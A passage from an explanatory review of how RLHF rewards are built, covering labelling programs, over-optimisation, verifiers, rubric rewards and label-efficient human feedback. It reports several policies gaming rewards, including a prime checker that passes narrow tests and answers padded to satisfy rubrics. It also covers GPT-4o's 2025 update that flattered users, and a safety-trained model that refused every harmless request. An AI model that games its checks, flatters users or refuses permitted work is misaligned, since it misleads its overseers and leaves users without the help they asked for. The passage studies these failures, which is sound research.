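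| | GPT-4 | 91.9 | 68.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 55.7 |
| JudgeLM | Programs | 66.8 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 72.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 67.9 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 73.7 | 65.1 |

With the Prometheus pairs, the reward model trained on the programs' labels overtook the one trained on GPT-4's labels mainly because the GPT-4 version got much worse. Its chat score fell by more than 23 points between 2025 and 2026, and its reasoning score fell by more than 26. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the 2026 experiment used about a third as many pairs and a different base model. But the 2025 scores show that a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can do far better than it did in 2026, so beating the 2026 version doesn't establish that programs give better labels.

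The programs produced only one large improvement, in reasoning with the JudgeLM pairs, where the score rose from 45.7% to 72.9%. Nearly all of the margin above chance comes from one set of mathematics problems, on which the reward model scored 97.5%. On code in six programming languages, it averaged 48%. The reward model may have learned to recognise something about how the correct mathematics solutions were written instead of learning to check them.

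More encouragingly, the reward models were more accurate than the programs that labelled their training data. On held-out pairs from Prometheus, the programs were 88.8% accurate and the reward model 92.2%. The reward model corrected some of the programs' mistakes, as the end model did in Lang and colleagues' film-review experiment. However, GPT-4 supplied the reference labels, so the gain is in predicting GPT-4's choices.

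### Are programs less biased?

A language model that judges answers can favour one for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first. Huang and colleagues tested this by altering one of two equally good answers and counting how often the verdict changed. They added decorative formatting, fake references, gendered wording or padding. In a separate test, they swapped the order of the two answers.

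Over the five tests, the programs changed their verdict an average of 12.1% of the time, less than any of the nine open-weight models in the comparison. That average depends heavily on the test that reverses the order of the two answers. The programs score each answer separately, so the order can't affect them, while Qwen2.5 14B changed its verdict on 40% of the pairs. A team using a language model can deal with this problem by asking it twice, with the order reversed the second time, as Kim and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 as a judge.

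On the other four tests, the programs changed their verdict 15.1% of the time on average, and six of the nine language models did better. The programs did worst on formatting, at 23.1%. This isn't surprising, because one of the ten rubrics is for programs that reward lists and headers. Another is for programs that look for "citations, specific names, dates, numbers" as signs of accuracy. An answer that gives the wrong number of presidential electors but links to a government website would probably score well on both.

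Readable code makes such problems easier to fix. Huang and colleagues gave a coding agent a list of the biases and had it edit the programs, for example by removing the bonus for bullet points. The average over the four tests fell to 9.5%, about the same as for Qwen2.5 14B. However, the edits targeted the same biases that the test measured, and the researchers don't report whether the edited programs still picked the preferred answer as often. The repair was also incomplete. Adding decorative formatting to an answer changed fewer verdicts than before, but the decorated answer won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

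### How far does this overturn the 2024 result?

The 2026 programs were right on 70% to 72% of the human-labelled pairs, and the 2024 rules were right on 53% of pairs in HH-RLHF. These figures come from different data, and nobody has published results for the newer programs on HH-RLHF alone. HH-RLHF is a particularly noisy dataset, whereas ties and most disputed pairs had already been removed from MultiPref and PandaLM.

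The 2024 study shows how much the dataset matters, since a rule that picks the longer answer was 70% accurate on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues don't report how that rule would have done on MultiPref or PandaLM. If it came close to 70% there too, Opus's programs would have added very little. In another experiment, they took programs written for one dataset, set new thresholds, selected programs again, and applied them to another dataset. The programs lost only 1.6 points on average. That could mean the programs capture widely shared standards of quality, or that they measure general features such as length and detail.

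The ablations are evidence that the programs did improve. A stronger language model wrote much better programs than GPT-4o did, at least when measured against GPT-4's preferences, and the rubrics helped on MultiPref, where the preferences came from people. Rules can predict a fair number of clear preferences, especially when a team has a few hundred labels for choosing among the rules, so it seems wrong to conclude from the 2024 study that they can't.

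Hauptvogel and colleagues also found in 2024 that merged labels stopped helping once a reward model had several thousand human labels. Neither version of PAJAMA tested this, so the finding still stands. Both versions compared programs with labels from a language model, so they show at most that programs can be a cheaper form of AI feedback. Neither went on to train a policy with the reward model, so they don't show whether a policy would exploit the features that the programs count.

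## When can a program supply the reward in reinforcement learning?

A program that predicts 70% of people's choices can still make a bad reward, because errors in a reward affect training differently from errors in labels. A classifier is trained on a fixed set of examples. If 30% of the labels on a group of similar examples are wrong at random, the classifier can still learn the right answer from the other 70%. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers. If the reward overrates some kind of answer, the policy will write more answers of that kind, which makes the errors more common.

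### What happens to a length rule

Suppose a policy writes answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words equally often, and readers rate these lengths 1, 2, 5, 4 and 3 out of 5. The longer answer is better in seven of the ten possible pairs of different lengths. A rule that prefers the longer answer is therefore 70% accurate, the same accuracy it had on MT-Bench.

If length becomes the reward, the short answers disappear first. Once the policy writes only answers of 300, 400 or 500 words, the average rating has risen from 3 to 4, but the rule is now wrong on every pair. Training continues because longer answers still get a higher reward, and the average rating falls back to 3 when every answer has 500 words. If the policy can write 1,000 words, training will push it to that length too. The rule's 70% accuracy applied only to the answers that the policy wrote at the start.

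Ordinary RLHF has had a milder version of this problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and pairs built by prompting a language model (RLCD). They then compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning to see how much of the gain in reward did not come from length.

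| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after, in tokens (word fragments) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when an answer has the target length. It did about as well as the learned reward, which is a poor result for the reward models. However, language models judged which answers were better, and they may favour long answers too. The formula also had a target chosen by the researchers and a penalty on drifting from the starting model, two safeguards that a plain length rule lacks. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to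 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy optimises an imperfect reward. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

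They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. The gain in gold score followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far a policy has drifted from its starting point. The constant α describes the early benefit and β how quickly the errors take over. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. In their experiments, the usual penalty on drift had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

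Independent random noise wouldn't normally cause the fall. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any increase in the score reflects better quality, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the noise has a different distribution or the errors depend on what the policy writes, as they do with answer length.

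Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use up. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Since log M grows slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

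The same pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. This is encouraging for noisy labels in general, but less so for labelling functions, because the reversals were independent of one another, whereas functions that all favour long answers make the same mistake repeatedly. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, rather than training a new policy.

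### Can developers just correct for length?

Subtracting points for length can shorten answers but cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty of up to eight points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The last two changes did not occur when the researchers trained with the same reward model and no length penalty.

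They explain that length and confidence both correlate with high scores, so when longer answers stop earning extra reward, training pushes the policy towards confident ones. They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. To find out, a team has to optimise against the corrected reward and examine the new answers. None of the 30 published corrections Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to show it had worked.

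A correction can also become outdated as reward models change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect answer. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. For a newer model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 71% and 85%. Penalising length would worsen the newer model's bias towards concise answers.

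DPO needs no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same over-optimisation with it. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Bad comparisons do more harm than bad examples

Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, before they train it on comparisons between answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested how well each stage works when the supervision is unreliable. A small language model wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and the researchers used both to train a larger model on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

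Fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations still produced a better model than the one that generated them. DPO on the flawed comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. With perfect comparisons, DPO improved the model on the mathematics task, so errors in the comparisons were at least part of the problem.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to over-optimisation. A weak penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model let the policy exploit errors in the comparisons, while a strong one kept it too close to that model to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. They got better results by using the same kind of comparison to edit the dataset. Whenever the judge preferred the model's answer to a demonstration, they replaced the demonstration with that answer, then fine-tuned the model again on the improved set. This method also beat DPO when people working under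 time limits supplied the demonstrations and comparisons.

The result suggests that crude labelling functions are safer to use for cleaning up training examples than for supplying the reward. Snorkel AI used them this way when it filtered out half of a dataset. A wrong vote then leaves one bad example in the data, and the policy never trains directly on the vote.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

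Feedback from real people can cause the same problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

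Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

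OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

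### Rewards that check the result

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program supplies the reward. The objective is the same as in RLHF, except that the result of the program's check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, replaces the reward model's score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the recent progress of reasoning models to this method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main uses: comparing a mathematical result with an answer key, running unit tests on code, checking formal proofs, looking up facts in a database and recording who won a game.

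Unlike most labelling functions, a verifier of this kind is equally accurate whichever policy wrote the answer. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs still does so after a million training steps, so the policy can score better only by proving more. The length rule lacked this property because it measured length, which was merely correlated with quality in the early answers.

The same program can be a good reward for one prompt and a bad one for another. A word count is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, but if the user asked for at most 200 words, it can check that instruction perfectly. It checks only that instruction, so a policy could still get the reward for a bad response, such as following the goldfish poem's rule by writing "Goldfish. Goldfish. Goldfish."

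Developers therefore tend to combine format checkers with another way of scoring answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. A language model scores the answer on every question. Where code can check the answer, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the system also runs a program and averages the two scores. The researchers used these scores to rank pairs of answers, then trained a model on the pairs with DPO. The model improved on all five benchmarks in the study, whereas training with two leading reward models helped on some and hurt on others. Early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every list a question about whether the answer addresses the request directly.

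### How policies get past the checkers

A unit test checks only the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests only use numbers up to 10. This function passes all of them:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 3, 5, 7)
```

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into verifiers for mathematics, code and structured calls to other software. Even simple search and learning methods found wrong answers that these verifiers accepted, and earned high rewards with few correct answers. The paper recommends testing a verifier with many odd inputs before training starts, which is called fuzzing.

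A verifier's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit its bugs. Suppose a policy can solve 60% of a set of hard problems, and the verifier has a bug that makes it always accept one peculiar kind of wrong answer. If only one in a thousand answers is of this kind at the start of training, the bug barely affects the verifier's measured accuracy. But real attempts get an average reward of 0.6 and these wrong answers get 1, so if the policy learns to produce them reliably, training will favour them.

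A verifier that rejects correct answers is less dangerous than one that accepts wrong answers. If it rejects a fifth of all correct answers at random, a correct answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns nothing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compared verifiers that had been deliberately degraded in different ways. Across four of them, the damage increased 2.3 times as fast with the size of the error when the verifier was too lenient as when it was too strict.

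More training data won't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during this kind of training is in general not enough to detect these errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct answers. The label model likewise can't detect a mistake when all its functions agree on it. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the answers with a more reliable source and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, this partial auditing reduced the accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

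Most tasks have no exact verifier. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a "reliability cliff" in tests of AI agents, where the reward's agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the reward mechanically.

### OpenAI's rules for safe behaviour

Some rewards are reliable because the developers decide what counts as good, so nobody has to predict whether readers would like a response. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for requests that a chatbot should refuse. The company's policy says that such a refusal should contain a brief apology, state that the model can't help and avoid judging the user.

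The researchers broke the policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains judgmental language". Code can't check most of these, so a language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each one is true. The total reward is

r(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where r is an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. To find the weights wᵢ, they had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that gives the user the forbidden content. The policy fixes the order of these answers, so nobody has to label them. The fitting procedure looks for weights that put each better answer at least one point ahead of each worse one. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the questions put to the grading model.

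The team compared the resulting model with one trained on human safety ratings and one trained without safety data. Its researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

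F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained with rules had the best balance, but the one trained on human ratings was safer. In a separate test on 790 unsafe requests from real users, an outside safety classifier passed 86% of the answers from the model without safety training, 95% from the one trained with rules and 99% from the one trained on human ratings. Whether rules or human ratings are better depends on how a company weighs unsafe answers against needless refusals.

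The human ratings also had a flaw that the researchers found only after training a model on them. That first model refused every harmless request in the test set and got a perfect safety score. The ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a harmless request is a mistake. The researchers had to fix the data before making the comparison.

The rules depend on a capable grading model. On the 518 labelled answers, the largest model was 94% accurate and the smallest 44%. The rules also cover only behaviour that a company can describe in a page or two, so the formula still includes the helpfulness model.

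### Grading against a rubric

Rubric rewards apply the same approach to open-ended questions by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer and write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the simplest version the reward is

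r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

Training on rubrics raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with training on a single overall mark from the judge. The 31% gain came from showing the judge the rubric and letting it weigh the criteria itself. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. In a smaller experiment, models trained on rubrics scored 35.9%, those trained on an overall mark scored 23.9%, and those trained on an overall mark from a judge that could see the reference answer scored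 31.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the reference answer.

The HealthBench results are also not fully independent of the training, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. The gain on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is harder to inflate but was smaller, at up to 7%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what a policy learns from such a judge. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge, and had a panel of three leading models grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy had just begun to satisfy, the panel unanimously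 rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, didn't state the required point or covered only the general topic. The medical model trained with this judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Rubric training can therefore work with a weak judge if somebody knows when to stop, but the judge's own scores couldn't be used to decide this because they kept rising.

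A stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is what one would expect from rubrics that mostly list things to include, but the study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and language models did all the judging.

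The weighted sum is another weakness because, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an answer can make up for missing an essential point by meeting one important criterion and one optional one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies such compensation as a route to reward hacking. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the policy can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite solution and rubrics for open-ended questions, and the mixture did better than either alone.

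### Weaver: a label model for verifiers

If every available judge is imperfect, a label model might combine several into a better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system built to do this. Weaver's labelling functions are 33 open-weight reward models and language-model judges, which the paper calls verifiers. A language model writes 100 answers to a question, every verifier scores every answer, and Weaver picks the answer most likely to be correct.

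The usual label model needed several changes. Some verifiers give continuous scores and others a yes or no, so Weaver converts all their outputs to yes-or-no votes. People can rewrite a labelling function that works badly, but they can't easily edit a pretrained reward model, so Weaver discards the poor ones. The method also requires the share of answers that are correct, which varies a lot between tasks, so Weaver estimates it from a labelled 1% of the questions, typically five to ten questions.

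It can then estimate how reliable the verifiers are from how often they agree. Let p be the share of correct answers, aᵢ the chance that verifier i approves a correct answer and bᵢ the chance that it approves an incorrect one. If the verifiers err independently,

P(verifiers 1 and 2 both approve) = p·a₁a₂ + (1 − p)·b₁b₂.

Weaver calculates the left side from the votes. It then looks for the values of a and b that best fit the equations for every pair of verifiers, along with a simpler equation for how often each verifier approves an answer.

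The researchers tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

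Weaver scored 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored with a single answer. The unweighted average did worse than the best-ranked reward model alone, so it matters a great deal here which verifiers a team trusts. The researchers also explored fitting separate label models to easy and hard questions, which they distinguished by how many of the generated answers were right. That appears to require an answer key, so if the 87.7% includes this step, a team without a key might do less well. Adding more verifiers brought diminishing returns because they tended to share biases on the hard questions.

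Weaver is the best evidence so far that the label model works on the outputs of modern language models, but it solves an easier problem than RLHF does. Every question in the four test sets has a right answer, so the hidden label that the label model estimates really exists. Weaver also picks the best answer from a fixed set of 100, which is a fairly small amount of optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 3.6 by Gao and colleagues' measure. No policy is trained, so none can learn which mistakes the verifiers share. Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave RLHF to future work, and even then propose using Weaver's labels only for reasoning and mathematics.

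## What do people still contribute to RLHF?

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so a person or a model has to judge the responses. People might be needed to supply the preferences, to label every pair of responses, or to check the trained model. The evidence is stronger for some of these needs than for others. Language models already label pairs about as usefully as paid annotators on some tasks. People are harder to replace in deciding what the labels should reward and in finding out whether training worked.

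### Principles instead of labels

In 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed constitutional AI, in which developers write a short list of principles for a model's behaviour. The model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles. Later it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices become the preference labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF on summarising text. Human judges preferred each method's summaries to those of a model with only ordinary fine-tuning about 70% of the time, and liked the two methods' summaries equally.

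A principle works a bit like a labelling function, since somebody writes it once and a machine applies it to any number of examples. But a language model interprets the principle, so nobody has to turn "harmless" into code. The best argument for replacing annotators is that people still decide what counts as good but no longer have to repeat the decision 100,000 times.

The approach also works outside chat. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a person states the objectives in words, and a language model compares two stretches of simulated traffic. It assesses each stretch separately on every objective, then picks the better one or reports that it isn't confident. The researchers drop the pairs it isn't confident about. Bukharin and colleagues' earlier traffic system needed an expert to rank the factors, whereas here the language model weighs them.

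That weighing is also the weak point, because principles rarely specify how to trade one quality against another. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge summaries on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Their prompt gives more weight to criteria near the top of the list, but also includes the line "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". The labels therefore depend on unwritten weights that GPT-4o supplies. In the experiment on answers that use personal facts, weights fitted to people's choices predicted strong preferences much better than a language model's overall verdict did.

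People also influence the result by writing or selecting prompts. A principle about medical advice has no effect if the training prompts include no medical questions. According to Lambert, writing prompts is now one of the main uses of human data, along with creating tasks that are difficult for the best models.

### How good are AI labels?

Xu and colleagues ran experiments that allow a fairly direct comparison of AI labels with human ones. They used two datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR (which has about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts). For each source of labels, they trained a small model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

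| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues corrected the human labels by training a reward model on all of them, then reversing every label that differed from the model's prediction. These were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treat the corrected labels as the truth in all their other experiments.

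GPT-4o came within two points of the uncorrected human labels on both datasets, and uncorrected labels are what developers get when they buy human labels. The paper emphasises GPT-4o's larger gap from the corrected labels, which is 6.5 points on HH-RLHF. Newer models would probably do better, so the case for paying people to label ordinary pairs looks weak here.

Human labels improved when a model smoothed them out, presumably because many of their mistakes were random, but AI labels didn't improve in the same way. When Xu and colleagues retrained reward models for five rounds on AI labels with no human input, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%. This is probably because a language model's mistakes are consistent, so the reward model learns them too. However, accuracy here means agreement with the corrected human labels, so where those labels were wrong, a correct AI label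 counted as a mistake.

### Asking people about the doubtful pairs

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF) uses AI labels for most pairs and sends people the ones that the AI probably mislabelled.

A language model first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair they calculate

Δ = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋),

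where y₊ is the answer that the language model preferred and y₋ is the other one. If Δ is large, the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. If it is near zero, the reward model found little to separate the two answers. A negative Δ means that the reward model disagrees with the label it was trained on.

The researchers sort the pairs by Δ. They trust the labels with the highest Δ and reverse those with the lowest without human review, because the reward model's scores strongly contradict them. People label the pairs just above the reversed ones. The researchers then train the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them, and on AI labels with a high Δ. They leave out much of the middle, where the labels are doubtful, and then repeat the cycle. To save labels, they run this process on a random quarter of the dataset and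 use the final reward model to relabel the rest.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the dataset (about 9,700 pairs) raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% (about 6,500 pairs) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Training on the whole relabelled dataset raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

Most of the improvement came from choosing which pairs people labelled. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs added only about one point on HH-RLHF. That is roughly the expected gain, because if a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, relabelling a random 6% of the pairs corrects 1.5% of the dataset.

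How researchers add the human labels to the training set matters just as much. The full method repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI ones. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of this method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF. Five rounds without those two steps reached 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels.

Models trained on RLTHF's labels had win rates of 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, a little over two points higher than models trained on the corrected human labels. This lead could easily be chance, because a very small change in the data seems able to move the win rate by more than that. Adding human labels for random pairs to GPT-4o's labels raised the win rate on HH-RLHF by 3.3 points, although this could only have corrected very few labels.

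A bigger problem is that nobody labelled anything for the study. Wherever RLTHF called for a human label, the study used the corrected one from the public dataset. A model had already changed a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels, which presumably made them easier for another model to predict. An accuracy of 90% against the original labels would be implausible, since Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers had agreed on only 63% of pairs. Real annotators would also get the hardest pairs, which they would probably label more slowly and less consistently. The figure of 6% to 7% is best read as what the method could achieve with unusually reliable annotators.

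Like the label model, RLTHF can miss systematic mistakes. Suppose the language model always prefers the answer with more links. The reward model learns that preference and gives those labels a high Δ, so RLTHF doesn't send them to people for review. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few pairs from the top of the ranking, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. This check would expose a general misunderstanding of the task, but a mistake in 1% of the trusted labels would turn up only once or twice, if at all.

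*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also gives a limited number of pairs to people and the rest to AI, then trains with DPO on both sets of labels. It measures success by how well the labels represent several personas, which stand for users with different preferences. This changes which pairs people should label, because a set of labels can be right for most users and still misrepresent a minority, which counting errors alone wouldn't reveal.

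The same paper describes HyPER, a method that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025. It predicts how good a reward model would be if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks a mixture. They tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy.

Developers can also get by with fewer human labels without using AI feedback. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) replace random pairs with a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, so that each answer is compared with others that have similar results so far. Combined with an estimate of how much each comparison would reveal, this did significantly better than the other methods they tried when labels were scarce. The drawback is that people disagree most about closely matched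 answers.

### What a ranking leaves out

All these schemes try to collect accurate comparisons at a lower cost. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved that even unlimited, perfect comparisons can lead to a model far worse than the best one available.

A pretrained model can be viewed as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. In this view, further training teaches it which strategy to use for which question. The model can't tell every question apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

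A small example, simpler than the one in the paper, shows where the problem comes from. Suppose the model can't distinguish three questions and must choose one strategy for all of them. The table gives the value of each answer in two imaginary situations.

| Situation | Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer directly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A | Check each step | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
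| B | Answer directly | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| B | Check each step | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

In both situations, the direct answer wins on the first two questions and loses on the third, so the comparisons are identical. But checking is better in A and answering directly is better in B, so an algorithm given only the comparisons can't choose correctly in both. Ordinary RLHF would choose direct answers each time because, as earlier work had shown, it favours the strategy that wins on more questions, regardless of the margins.

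Zhao and colleagues generalise this to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from rankings. If the model has m strategies, there is always some goal for which the best achievable result beats the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. They call this factor distortion, a term from voting theory. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it, even if they are of the model's latest answers.

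Inconsistent judges offer a way out, oddly enough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who choose one answer 73% of the time reveal that its score is higher by 1. Such differences can be added up over many questions, which is exactly the information that perfect comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can verify that people's choices follow this formula. They also prove that a close relative of it fails. If the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is

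u(A) / [u(A) + u(B)],

where u is an answer's value, the choices reveal only the ratio between two answers to the same question. They don't reveal whether that question matters more than another, and the best strategy can depend on that.

The theorem proves that, in the worst case, a bad goal exists for every model, but it does not show that the goals developers care about are like that. The result also depends heavily on the model being unable to tell questions apart. If the model could recognise question 3 in the example, it could check its steps there and answer the others directly, and comparisons would be enough.

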